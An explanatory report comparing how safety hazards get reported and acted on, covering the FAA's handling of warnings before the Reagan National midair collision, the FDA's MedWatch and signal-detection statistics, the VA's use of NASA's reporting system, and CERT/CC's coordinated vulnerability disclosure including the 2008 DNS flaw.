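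In 2022 the group made a more modest request, asking the FAA to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including the place where the aircraft later collided. The FAA's charting office declined because the term "hotspot" applied to movement on the ground and the chart's specification did not provide for hotspots. The office did adopt the group's changes to helicopter zone boundaries, which were meant to reduce noise.

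These proposals went beyond reporting a close call, because the people who knew the airspace best had identified the hazard and worked out a correction. Their request about the hotspots had reached the office responsible for the chart.

### Why nothing followed

*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Jennifer Homendy's testimony to Congress as the NTSB's chairwoman, gives the board's explanation. FAA staff who reviewed the preliminary risk reports mostly asked whether anyone had broken a rule, but a helicopter under visual separation could pass dangerously close to an airliner without breaking one. Reviewers also had different ideas of what counted as a possible collision, and the FAA had no standard measure of "too close".

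The FAA manager responsible for safety in the eastern region said the reviewers did not normally search the voluntary reports. A reviewer looking at a radar track would therefore not have known that a pilot had reported a similar scare at the same place. The FAA also did not routinely look for patterns across the radar encounters. It introduced a process for doing so in 2022 but withdrew it after three months for revision. By January 2026 the revised version was in use only in limited areas.

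Each organisation had a different part of the evidence. PSA could see its own pilots' reports but not the FAA's radar data on close encounters. The Army did not belong to the national data-sharing programme and did not ask the FAA for data. Helicopter crews often did not know they had set off an alarm in an airliner's cockpit, because nobody told them. When one helicopter operator found out, it changed its procedures. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the board, Price (2026) points out that the FAA requires operators to share hazard information with outsiders but did not require the same of its own air traffic organisation.

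The evidence on whether staff were afraid to report is mixed. A quality control specialist who had worked at the tower told investigators, after she retired, that managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility "look bad". She also said she suffered retaliation for raising concerns. Other staff were also afraid to speak. Yet controllers said they felt comfortable using their voluntary programme, and they filed about 40 reports a year there on all subjects. Discouragement may well have prevented some reports, but it does not explain why those received were not acted on.

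Fear explains even less in the Army's case. Its pilots told investigators that they were comfortable raising safety concerns, and its near-miss system accepted anonymous reports. But the pilots usually just spoke to an officer after landing. None of those interviewed remembered filing a near-miss report, and they didn't say why.

### The NTSB's verdict and the FAA's response

The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failures first in its statement of probable cause. The agency had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, had failed to review its routes and data regularly, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. The air traffic system also relied too heavily on visual separation. The NTSB found other causes, including the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of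 the jet, the tower team's workload, and the Army's failure to make sure its pilots knew how inaccurate their altimeters could be. It listed poor data sharing as a contributing factor.

The NTSB made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. On safety data, it asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of such encounters, and promptly notify everyone involved in one. It asked the Transportation Department's inspector general to audit how air traffic facilities share data. It also asked the department to convene an independent panel on the safety culture of the FAA's air traffic organisation. The Army is to survey its helicopter pilots about what stops them from reporting.

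These changes would make a hazard like Route 4 much easier to see. They would be less help to people like the tower's working group, who had already seen the hazard, because none of the changes requires the FAA to answer a proposal or explain a refusal.

The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the collision and removed the dangerous stretch of Route 4 from its charts on 14 March 2025, three days after the NTSB urgently recommended closing it whenever runway 33 was in use for landings. It later added cautionary areas to the Washington chart to show where helicopters and planes mix, close to what the controllers had asked for in 2022. In November 2025 it finished an audit of all its helicopter charts and set a deadline of 29 October 2026 to update them. It also announced a single safety management system for the whole agency. The FAA told the NTSB that it had analysed helicopter traffic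 around Reagan National, but it had not handed over the analysis by the time of the board's final report.

### Whether NASA's system failed

NASA, the neutral recipient, arguably deserves blame. It held reports that described the hazard in some detail, and its analysts can send an alert when they see a hazard. The NTSB's analysis of the safety data mentions no NASA alert about these helicopters. NASA may never have issued one, or the NTSB may not have thought it important.

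But NASA would have struggled to recognise how serious the problem was. It received less than one relevant report a year, and an analyst reading about a crew that had safely avoided a helicopter might have had no reason to remember a similar report from two years earlier. The FAA owned the radar data that showed how routine these encounters were. If NASA failed, it was in not noticing a pattern that organisations with far more evidence also missed.

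The evidence better supports the other explanation, that nobody had a duty to respond. The FAA's air traffic organisation had access to the NASA reports, the controllers' reports and the radar data, and the NTSB concluded that it "was made aware" of the risk. Controllers inside the agency made proposals that were not anonymous and included a specific remedy, but these led to no more action than the NASA reports did. The FAA was able to remove the stretch of route within about six weeks of the fatal collision. The NTSB addressed none of its 50 recommendations to NASA.

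An FAA order made regional directors responsible for approving helicopter routes and required them to review the charts every year. The FAA could not produce records of any such review for the Washington chart. Although a regional director was responsible for the route, nobody had to reply to a particular warning about it, and apparently nobody checked that the annual reviews took place.

Some of this is easier to see now than it was in 2024, because investigators knew which airport and runway to examine, while the FAA was monitoring the whole country. That is a fair defence for missing a pattern in the radar data, but a weak one for turning down the proposed hotspots, because controllers had identified the exact location.

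An alert from NASA might not have changed the outcome, because it would have gone to the FAA, which had turned down its own controllers' request to move Route 4. But it would have left a dated record outside the FAA, unlike the controllers' request.

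## MedWatch, where anyone can report harm from a medical product

MedWatch covers drugs, medical devices and other products that the FDA regulates. Doctors, pharmacists and patients can report to it voluntarily, while manufacturers must report and must also pass on reports that other people send them. In response, the FDA can, for example, require a new warning on a drug's label or press a company to withdraw the product.

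### Why the FDA set it up

Trials before approval are too small to find every harm. A company applying to sell a new drug typically has safety data on several hundred to several thousand patients, according to *Introducing MEDWatch* (Kessler, 1993). If a drug seriously harms one user in 5,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has about a 55% chance of including no case. Patients outside trials also combine drugs in ways nobody has tested. Doctors' reports led the FDA to discover that terfenadine, a common allergy drug, could cause a dangerous heart rhythm in people also taking a particular antifungal or antibiotic.

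Before MedWatch began in 1993, the FDA collected reports about drugs and devices through separate forms and addresses. Kessler, who ran the agency at the time, thought this discouraged people from reporting. The separation could also hide the cause of a problem. Some patients had life-threatening allergic reactions during barium enemas, an X-ray procedure. Their doctors blamed the barium and reported the reactions to the FDA's drug centre, but the cause was latex on the tip of the device. MedWatch introduced a one-page form that covered both drugs and devices. Kessler thought such a form might have led the agency to the latex sooner.

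The controversy over silicone breast implants also helped prompt MedWatch, according to the trade publication Medtech Insight. The implants had been on the market for about 30 years when evidence of a possible link to autoimmune-like disorders began to accumulate. Kessler argued that doctors might have exposed the link much earlier if they had reported their cases. But in 1999 a committee of the Institute of Medicine found no convincing evidence that the implants caused such diseases. Earlier reports would have started the investigation sooner but could not have settled whether the implants were the cause.

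### Who reports, and by when

The single form has since become three. Companies now send most of their reports electronically, but the duties are the same.

| Who reports | Form | Duty and deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Health professionals | 3500 | Voluntary |
| Patients and other consumers | 3500B | Voluntary |
| Drug manufacturers | 3500A | 15 calendar days for a reaction that is both serious and unexpected; other reports go in periodic batches |
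| Device manufacturers | 3500A | 30 calendar days for deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them; 5 working days if the danger requires urgent action |
| Hospitals and similar facilities | 3500A | 10 working days for deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused |

A company's deadline runs from the day it learns of the event. A reaction is "unexpected" if the drug's label does not list it. It is "serious" if it kills someone, threatens their life, puts or keeps them in hospital, disables them, causes a birth defect or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. Device makers asked the FDA to drop hospitalisation, disability and birth defects from the choices on the 1993 form, because device law did not oblige them to report on those grounds, but the FDA kept all three.

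A usable report on a drug needs at least an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected product and a harmful event. Analysts can learn much more if the reporter adds the dose, the dates, the patient's other drugs and illnesses, and whether the problem stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug. The reporter does not have to prove that the product caused the harm. Kessler asked doctors to report suspicions without waiting for compelling evidence, but he did not want reports of every minor side effect. U.S. Pharmacist's *reporting adverse drug events* adds that a reaction that is not serious may still be worth reporting if it is missing from the label.

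Companies send well over 90% of the drug reports that the FDA receives, and health professionals and the public send the rest directly. Companies don't necessarily discover most of the problems, because many of their reports begin with a doctor or patient who contacted them. The forwarding rule requires companies to pass these reports on to the FDA.

This arrangement is weak because a company with an interest in the outcome often writes the version of events that the FDA reads. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing* (Kenner, 2026) reports that researchers found the FDA had let some device makers send incomplete, inaccurate and late information, which led to an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events. That number is small compared with the millions of reports the agency receives each year, but it could matter a great deal if many of the missing reports concerned the same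 few products.

MedWatch protects reporters less than ASRS does. The FDA keeps the patient's identity confidential but may give the reporter's name to the manufacturer unless the reporter asks it not to. When Kessler wrote, manufacturers being sued faced demands to reveal who had reported, and the FDA was opposing these demands in court. A 1995 rule bars both the agency and manufacturers from disclosing the names of voluntary reporters, with narrow exceptions. The FDA offers no equivalent of the limited immunity that pilots get, but doctors probably need it less, because states, not the FDA, license them. Doctors are more likely to fear a lawsuit from a patient.

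### How reports become a signal

Two cases can be enough to prompt a recall. A hospital noticed that two intensive care patients had too much potassium in their blood, and its laboratory found that the products used to feed them contained about twice as much potassium as the label listed. The FDA checked the manufacturer's other products, found the same fault throughout, and began a recall. Kessler reports that the agency traced 38 drug recalls in 1990 to reports about product quality.

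A drug that causes harm while working as designed is harder to identify. The patient was already ill, may have been taking several drugs, and might have had the same problem anyway. FDA staff read individual reports closely and also look for a *signal*, a pattern in the reports that suggests a product may be causing harm and that needs further study.

One common method is the *proportional reporting ratio*. It compares the share of one drug's reports that mention a particular harm with the share for all other drugs. Suppose that analysts are worried about liver injury from a new drug and find these reports:

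| | Liver injury | Any other problem |
|---|---|---|
| The new drug | a = 30 | b = 970 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 199,000 |

The ratio is

[a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = [30/1,000] / [1,000/200,000] = 3% / 0.5% = 6.

Liver injury makes up six times as large a share of reports about the new drug as of reports about other drugs. If the new drug were typical, analysts would expect about five reports of liver injury instead of 30.

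*Use of Proportional Reporting Ratios (PRRs) for Signal Generation from Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reports* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) proposed a rule for deciding which ratios deserve attention. The ratio must be at least 2, rest on at least three reports, and score at least 4 on the chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce. The example above scores about 122 on that test. In British reports on 15 newly marketed drugs, the rule picked out 481 pairs of a drug and a harm. About 70% were side effects that doctors already knew about, so the rule did find real side effects. Another 13% probably came from the patients' underlying diseases, and 17% needed further evaluation.

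Ratios based on very few reports are unreliable. If analysts expect 0.1 reports of a rare harm and receive one, the ratio is 10. The FDA's analysts use a related statistical method that pulls such ratios towards 1 until more reports arrive.

When FDA staff identify a possible signal, they enter it in a tracking system and evaluate it. A 2007 law requires the agency to publish new signals every quarter. FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* stresses that listing a drug does not mean that the drug causes the harm. After evaluating a signal, the agency may decide that no action is necessary, change the label, require special precautions, ask for more data, or have the drug suspended or withdrawn. The agency archives each quarterly report once every signal in it has an outcome.

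The doctor who sent a report gets no personal answer from this list, but anyone can use it to check what the FDA decided about the hazard. The Washington controllers who proposed moving Route 4 had no such record to consult.

### What the ratio cannot show

A ratio of 6 does not mean that the drug makes liver injury six times as likely. The same 30 reports would give the same ratio whether 10,000 patients took the drug or three million. To estimate how often the harm happens, researchers need to know how many people took the drug and how many of them were injured, including those whose injuries nobody reported.

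The ratio also cannot establish cause. For example, doctors may prescribe the new drug mainly to people whose livers are already failing, which alone could produce a high ratio.

Publicity can change the ratio even if the drug's effects stay the same. If a television story about liver injury prompts 30 more people to report old cases, the new drug has 60 reports of liver injury out of 1,030, and its ratio rises from 6 to nearly 12. If 2,000 people report nausea instead, the original 30 liver reports become 1% of the total and the ratio falls to 2, which could hide a real danger.

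### Two drugs that hurt the heart

Reports from outside the company worked quickly in the case of fenfluramine, a diet drug that doctors often prescribed together with phentermine. In *Valvular Heart Disease Associated with Fenfluramine–Phentermine* (Connolly et al., 1997), doctors at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota and a hospital in Fargo, North Dakota, described 24 women who had taken the combination, for about a year on average, and developed damaged heart valves. None had a history of heart disease. When surgeons operated on some of them, the valves looked unusual, and the damage resembled that caused by certain other drugs and by a rare kind of tumour.

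The FDA warned doctors on 8 July 1997 and asked them to report further cases. By the end of September it had 144 reports, including the original 24. The reports could not show how common the valve damage was, but doctors could look for it with ultrasound. Clinics examined 291 patients, most without symptoms, and found abnormal valves in roughly 30%. The manufacturers withdrew fenfluramine and its close relative dexfenfluramine on 15 September. Those first surveys had no proper comparison group, and some later studies found a smaller risk, especially in people who had taken the drugs only briefly.

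The withdrawal was impressively fast if counted from July 1997, but fenfluramine had been on the American market since 1973, although its use had grown enormously in the 1990s. Companies withdrew five drugs between September 1997 and September 1998, including the two diet drugs, and nearly 20 million Americans had taken at least one of the five.

Rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, was a much harder case for a reporting system. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, who were among the drug's main users. A doctor would find a heart attack in a 70-year-old patient far less surprising than damaged heart valves in a woman in her forties, and would probably not suspect a painkiller.

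The convincing evidence came from trials. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen in Patients with Rheumatoid Arthritis* (Bombardier et al., 2000) describes a trial in which about 8,000 patients took one of the two painkillers. Heart attacks occurred in 0.4% of those on rofecoxib and 0.1% of those on naproxen. Merck, which made rofecoxib, argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts. The trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group.

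A later trial, reported in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier et al., 2005), compared rofecoxib with a placebo. Among 2,586 patients, heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patients per year on rofecoxib and 0.78 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, more than five years after its approval.

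At these rates, about half of the events among people taking rofecoxib would have happened anyway. Individual reports were weak evidence because nothing in a single case showed whether the drug had caused the event. Better reporting might have drawn attention to the risk somewhat earlier, but it could not have replaced a comparison between people who took the drug and similar people who did not. It also wouldn't have fixed the slow response to the first trial, whose results were public almost four years before the drug was withdrawn.

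### How much goes unreported

Kessler cited a study of doctors in Rhode Island which estimated that about 1% of serious events reached the FDA. The usual estimate today is higher, though still low. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. These studies generally compared the number of reactions doctors reported with the number researchers found by a more thorough method, such as examining patients' records. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. In 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%.

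None of these figures can be used to correct the count for every drug. Thirty reports imply 500 cases if 6% of cases are reported, but 200 if 15% are. The studies in the review varied widely, and reporting changes with the age of the drug, news coverage and how unusual the harm is.

Under-reporting doesn't change the proportional reporting ratio if doctors report the same fraction of every kind of harm from every drug, because the fraction cancels out. Uneven reporting distorts it. If doctors report one in ten liver injuries from most drugs but only one in 50 from a new drug, because they have no reason to suspect it, a true ratio of 5 looks like 1.

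Hospital staff also fail to report much of what goes wrong, although these counts include errors in care as well as reactions to products. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement estimated that people report 10% to 20% of errors, and that 90% to 95% of the reported errors cause no harm. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration's National Patient Safety Program* (2009) cites this estimate and several studies in which computer searches of patients' records found many times more possible harms than staff had reported. Some of the harms flagged by these searches were false alarms.

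Fear only partly explains why doctors fail to report harm. Kessler thought doctors often mistook the effects of a drug for the course of the disease, and noted that only 14% of American medical schools required a course in the core skills of prescribing. García-Abeijón and colleagues (2023) reviewed later research in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*. They found that the most common factors were ignorance of what to report and what they called lethargy, which includes lack of time and interest. Confidentiality would do little about either, but an easier form might help, as might telling doctors what came of their reports, which Kessler promised the FDA would do more aggressively.

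### One database for everything

On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which is meant to replace the agency's separate databases. People still report through MedWatch, and the agency uses AEMS to store, analyse and publish their reports. The FDA (2026) says it had been processing about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, at a cost of about $37 million a year. It expects AEMS to save about $120 million over five years, nearly two-thirds of what the old systems would have cost.

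At its launch AEMS covered drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal food. The FDA planned to add medical devices, human food and tobacco products by the end of May. The law firm Morgan Lewis wrote in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) that companies' reporting duties did not change. The firm expected AEMS to let the public sort and graph device reports going back to 1986. The old database offered only the last decade. A common database should be particularly useful for investigating a hazard that involves both a drug and a device, like the latex on the enema tips.

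The biggest change for outsiders is speed. The FDA used to publish drug reports every quarter and now intends to publish reports on all the products it regulates in real time, with patients' identities removed. In *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former FDA associate commissioner Peter Pitts said it was very dangerous to release raw data that FDA staff had not vetted, because people would draw their own, possibly mistaken conclusions. He supported using AI to search the reports for signals, since there are too many for people to read. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* (2026) says it is unclear whether or how anyone will check the claims in real-time reports.

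The reports published quarterly were also unverified, so the objection is stronger as an argument about timing than about accuracy. FDA staff used to have some weeks to look at a cluster of reports before outsiders saw it. Now a journalist or a lawyer looking for clients may find it first, and the resulting publicity may bring in more reports of the same harm. But outside researchers can also notice a real hazard sooner, and may look at products that FDA staff have not had time to examine.

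The FDA also plans to use AEMS for consumer complaints, allegations of misconduct and whistleblower submissions. This might help it connect a complaint about a factory with injuries from the factory's products. It might also discourage reports from people who come to see the safety database as a place for accusations. Pilots' distrust of the FAA's programme in 1975 is a reason to take that possibility seriously, though most people who report to MedWatch have little to fear from the FDA.

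AEMS still appears to be unfinished, as the FDA says it is "implementing" the system. The agency's older public data service, openFDA, still publishes device reports and updated them on 20 October 2026. The FDA warns users to assume that all results are unvalidated. One openFDA breakdown by type of problem includes 71,178 reports of harm with no identified fault in the device or its use, and another 17,327 with too little information to classify the problem. A better database makes such reports easier to find, but the missing details have to come from the manufacturers and hospitals that sent the reports.

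### NASA's reporting system for hospitals

MedWatch is mainly for reporting harm from products, so it is a poor fit for a nurse who nearly gives a patient the wrong drug because two bottles look alike. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the largest health system in the United States, tried to fill this gap by copying ASRS. It asked NASA for advice in 1997, and the two agencies signed an agreement in May 2000 to create the Patient Safety Reporting System (PSRS). Nextgov's *Diagnosing errors at VA* (2000) reported that the VA would pay NASA $8.2 million to develop a prototype by 2003.

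NASA handled these reports almost the same way as pilots' reports, according to NASA's *What is the PSRS?*, and sent bulletins about serious hazards across the hospital system. Connell, who directed ASRS, thought the VA was a promising place to try this, partly because federal law already protected the VA's safety records from disclosure in lawsuits.

Few people used it. The Office of Inspector General counted about 750 reports from fiscal years 2002 to 2007, between 84 and 196 a year. The system cost more than $11 million over that period, or roughly $15,000 a report. By comparison, ASRS received 45,603 reports in 2007 alone (Connell, 2011, *Aviation Safety Reporting System*).

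That comparison is a little unfair, because more people work in aviation and airlines forward many of their own reports to NASA, but the gap is still very large after accounting for both. Connell estimated that about 850,000 people could report to ASRS. In the first eight months of 2010, 24% of its reports came directly from them, which would be about 15,000 over the whole year, or 17 for every 1,000 potential reporters. The VA had 193,000 full-time-equivalent employees, so even in its best year the hospital system received about one report for every 1,000 employees.

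Many VA staff did not know that the system existed. For *VA Patient Safety Program* (2004), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed 81 randomly chosen doctors and nurses at four VA facilities. Only 51% had heard of confidential reporting to NASA, including some who recognised it only after an interviewer explained it. About three-quarters knew what a close call was. Ignorance of the system can reduce reporting, but if half of the VA's clinicians knew about it, ignorance can hardly explain so few reports.

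A more likely reason is that staff had less to gain from reporting to NASA than pilots did. A pilot who sends a report may avoid a suspension, but NASA seems to have offered hospital staff no similar benefit beyond confidentiality. The VA also had a competing system, which promised to look for causes instead of blaming individuals. Each hospital had a patient safety manager who took reports, and a team could then investigate and tell the reporter what it recommended. Between 2000 and the 2009 evaluation, these managers passed on 154,000 safety reports and close calls, and more than 400,000 common events such as falls. At one of the four facilities GAO visited, close-call reports were rare until the managers called patient safety a priority and introduced small rewards. Staff then made 240 in six months, more than NASA received from the entire VA in any of the six years.

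The strongest reason to keep a channel outside the hospital came from another of those four facilities, where many staff feared punishment and distrusted management. "We have a culture of back-stabbing here," one of them told GAO. The director of the VA's patient safety centre defended PSRS as a safety valve for people who would not otherwise report. The 750 reports could be worth $11 million if some exposed lethal hazards that nobody else would have mentioned. The inspector general's evaluation points to the hotlines available to staff and suggests that the VA consider eliminating PSRS, but it does not assess what the reports contained. Some of those hotlines were run by investigators of wrongdoing, including the inspector general, and a nurse who had just made a mistake might well have preferred to report to NASA.

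The VA's contract with NASA appears to have ended, though it is unclear when. By 2024 VA medical teams were reporting errors and close calls through an application shared with the military's health system (Defense Health Agency, 2024). NASA still offers PSRS to private and federal hospitals, but its *Patient Safety Reporting System* page names no current clients and describes the site as under revision. Staff can use the system only if their employer has arranged it with NASA in advance, so a hospital that its own staff distrust can decline to sign up.

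## CERT/CC as intermediary between finders and makers of software

When CERT/CC accepts a report of a software vulnerability, its staff privately send it to the maker, set a date for publication, and normally publish on that date even if the maker has no fix. Security researchers call this *coordinated disclosure* and a third party that arranges it a *coordinator*. CERT/CC has no more legal power than NASA, but it can tell a maker when the public will learn about the problem.

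### A centre founded after a worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another across the internet. It got in through flaws in common Unix software and by guessing weak passwords. It then kept reinfecting the same machines until they were too overloaded to do other work. The usual estimate, little better than a guess, is that it reached 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then online.

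Programmers at several universities worked out how to stop the worm within about a day. Telling everyone else was harder, because the programmers normally used email and many administrators had disconnected their machines to keep the worm out. A friend of Morris anonymously posted instructions for stopping it, but the congested network delayed the message until it was too late to help.

Later that month DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, set up CERT/CC at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon. According to CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), its charter included helping experts communicate while solving security problems and giving them a central point for identifying and correcting vulnerabilities.

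The Defense Department still funded the centre in 2000, according to Menke's *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days* (2000). The centre's web form now names another sponsor, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of the Department of Homeland Security. The SEI remains a federally funded research centre with a defence sponsor. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an alert from the law firm K&L Gates, explains that such a centre must stay free of conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private companies, so that companies can trust it with sensitive information.

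CERT/CC is less independent of the American government than of software makers. The SEI must fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor, and CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lets sponsors receive details of a flaw before the public does, without limiting what they may do with those details. That could worry a foreign maker, or a finder who suspects that an intelligence agency would rather use a flaw than see it fixed.

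### From report to public note

CERT/CC advises finders to contact the maker first. Finders can fill in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* if the maker ignores them or if too many makers are involved. The form covers the product and version, a technical description of the flaw, and the conditions an attacker would need. Finders may use a pseudonym. CERT/CC gives a finder's contact details to the makers unless the finder asks it not to.

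CERT/CC usually replies to a reporter within 24 to 48 hours. Analysts then try to verify the report and decide whether to take the case. Unlike NASA, which accepts almost any report about aviation safety, CERT/CC turns many reports away. It commonly does so because few people use the software, the reporter has supplied no working demonstration or proposed patch, or the reporter only wants a reference number. It may also decline a good report for lack of staff. According to an older page, *Report a Vulnerability*, CERT/CC gives priority to flaws that affect several makers or that threaten safety, critical infrastructure or national security, and it also favours industries that are new to vulnerability disclosure.

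If the analysts accept the case, they look for the affected makers. This can be slow, because one company's product often contains another's code, and sometimes only the maker can check whether its product is vulnerable. CERT/CC therefore often warns makers whose products turn out to be safe.

Since 2020, CERT/CC has coordinated cases through a website called the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). Before that, analysts ran cases by email and often had to relay messages between the parties. In VINCE, the reporter, the makers and the analysts can write in one private workspace. CERT/CC says it made the change partly to speed up cases with many makers and partly to build trust.

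The parties then negotiate over the fix and the publication date. The default is to publish after 45 days, which CERT/CC's disclosure policy counts from the initial report and its step-by-step guide counts from the first attempt to contact the maker. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair requires a change to an industry standard or to the core of an operating system. CERT/CC's *For Reporters* confirms that the centre can publish even if a maker never answers.

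One or two weeks before publication, analysts send a draft to the makers and the reporter for comment. The final *vulnerability note* describes the flaw, any remedy and the status of each maker's product. It includes statements from makers who reject the finding.

Each flaw also gets an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, a public catalogue run by the non-profit MITRE. The identifier lets a hospital's security team, for example, confirm that a patch from one company and a warning from another concern the same flaw. More than 530 organisations can issue identifiers. If the software's maker is one of them, CERT/CC lets the maker assign the identifier. Otherwise, CERT/CC usually assigns it.

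CERT/CC's *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (16 November 2026) illustrates how complicated a real case can be. The Mac's file system can treat two spellings of a name, such as one with "ß" and one with "ss", as the same file. Several programs compared the spellings character by character and treated them as different files. An attacker could exploit the mismatch to overwrite a protected file. CERT/CC notified Apple on 20 May, two Apache projects on 27 May and others in June.

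Five programs received CVE identifiers, and the makers of at least some of them released fixes. Apache Commons rejected the report, saying the fault would lie in other people's code that used its software, but offered to help build a feature that would do the job correctly. The note appeared 180 days after the first notification, compared with the default of 45. The note does not include a reason for the delay, though a case with so many makers was likely to take longer than the default.

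The reporter in that case, Tomas Illuminati, could have published earlier, because CERT/CC treats reporters as the owners of their information and lets them disclose it at any time. Reporters can also follow their cases in VINCE, whereas a pilot who writes to NASA has to look for the outcome in a newsletter.

Reporters get little legal protection. K&L Gates points to a Justice Department policy, revised in 2022, that tells federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main computer crime law. A later administration could revoke the policy, and it does not stop companies from suing or states from prosecuting. CERT/CC can keep a reporter's name from the software maker, but it cannot offer anything like the FAA's waiver.

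### Why a deadline gives CERT/CC leverage

A software maker has good reasons to put off repairing a flaw. Its engineers could be working on new features, and a hurried patch might break something. While the flaw stays secret, the maker loses little by waiting, because customers bear most of the harm from an attack and may never learn that the maker knew about the flaw.

A publication date gives a software maker a reason to fix a reported flaw. After that date, customers can ask why they have no patch, and attackers can read about the flaw. The maker cannot delay publication simply by ignoring CERT/CC's letter. CERT/CC doesn't need the power to order a repair, because the maker expects its customers to demand one.

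CERT/CC's role as an intermediary depends on the maker believing that it will publish even without a fix. CERT/CC adopted its 45-day rule on 9 October 2000, after years of complaints that it waited too long for makers (CERT/CC, 2000). Some still criticized the rule. Alan Paller, a security trainer quoted by Government Technology, said that attackers did not need 45 days, so keeping quiet for that long helped them. He conceded that no policy could satisfy both sides of the debate.

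CERT/CC says its 45-day deadline is already tough for a large organisation to meet, and doubts that a shorter one would help. To makers who want silence until a fix exists, it replies that finders would lose patience and publish by themselves, often with working attack code. This argument depends on finders being able to publish elsewhere, which they can, so a maker that rejects CERT/CC's terms may get worse ones from an angry researcher.

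The threat of publication gives CERT/CC little leverage over a maker that has no reputation to lose or no longer supports the product. The leverage is also weak when nobody can build a fix in the time available, because users would then learn of a danger they may be unable to remove.

### Whether disclosure speeds up patches

Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and several colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon, tested the argument with CERT/CC's own records. The main study is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang. They combined CERT/CC's data with data from SecurityFocus, a company that published reports of flaws, and measured how long each maker took to release a patch. They then used a statistical model to compare a maker's chance of releasing a patch before and after the flaw became public.

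They found that disclosure made makers that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. For example, a maker with a 1% chance of releasing its patch on any given day would take 69 days to reach an even chance of having released it. If disclosure raised the daily chance to 2.5%, it would take 28 days.

Makers also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source projects responded faster than companies with proprietary code. Makers were slower to respond to flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed. CERT/CC may have put extra pressure on makers, or it may have chosen flaws that they would have fixed quickly anyway.

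The main result has the same difficulty, because nobody chose at random which flaws to disclose. Some flaws may have become public because attackers were already using them, in which case the maker would have hurried even without the publicity. The study could adjust for a flaw's severity but not for everything that made it urgent. The data also come from the early 2000s, when far fewer makers had a team to handle outside reports. The finding is good evidence that publicity speeds up patches, but the factor of two and a half probably shouldn't be applied to a company in 2026.

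*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) presents a mathematical model in which a software maker always patches later than would be best for society, and a well-chosen deadline makes it patch sooner. The paper does not single out CERT/CC's 45-day deadline as the best one. The best deadline depends on how much the repair costs and how quickly attackers would find the flaw, neither of which is easy to know in a real case.

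A patch can also help attackers, because they can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) examined attacks on decoy computers. When a maker patched a flaw that had been secret, attacks on it jumped and then gradually declined. Users who delayed installing the patch may have been in more danger than before its release. The speed at which makers release patches is therefore only a partial measure of success.

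### The DNS flaw of 2008

Software makers had little choice but to cooperate over a flaw that Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher, found in the Domain Name System (DNS) in early 2008. DNS translates a name, such as a bank's web address, into the numerical address of the computer that hosts the site. A DNS server that does not know an address asks another server and stores the reply. If an attacker's forged reply arrives before the real one, the server may store the false address and send the bank's customers to the attacker's machine.

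The main defence was a random number in each question, one of 65,536 possible values, which the reply had to match. An attacker who failed to guess it before the real reply arrived normally had to wait, sometimes for a day, until the server forgot the stored address and asked again. Kaminsky realised that the attacker could avoid the wait by asking about one made-up name after another under the bank's domain, since each name gave a new chance to guess. A forged reply to any of them could also include a false address for the bank itself.

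If an attacker can deliver 100 forged replies in each race, the chance of winning one race is about 0.15%. The attacker then needs about 450 races for an even chance of success, which might take only minutes. The fix was to vary a second number, the port from which the server sent its question. This could multiply the possibilities by up to about 64,000, raising the number of races needed to tens of millions.

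The flaw was in the design of the DNS protocol, so it affected software from many makers. If Microsoft had patched first, anyone who studied the patch could have attacked other makers' customers. Kaminsky took the problem to Paul Vixie, a leading DNS engineer, and 16 experts met at Microsoft's headquarters on 31 March. CERT/CC helped contact makers. Microsoft, Cisco, the makers of the widely used BIND software and others released patches together on 8 July, and CERT/CC published its note the same day.

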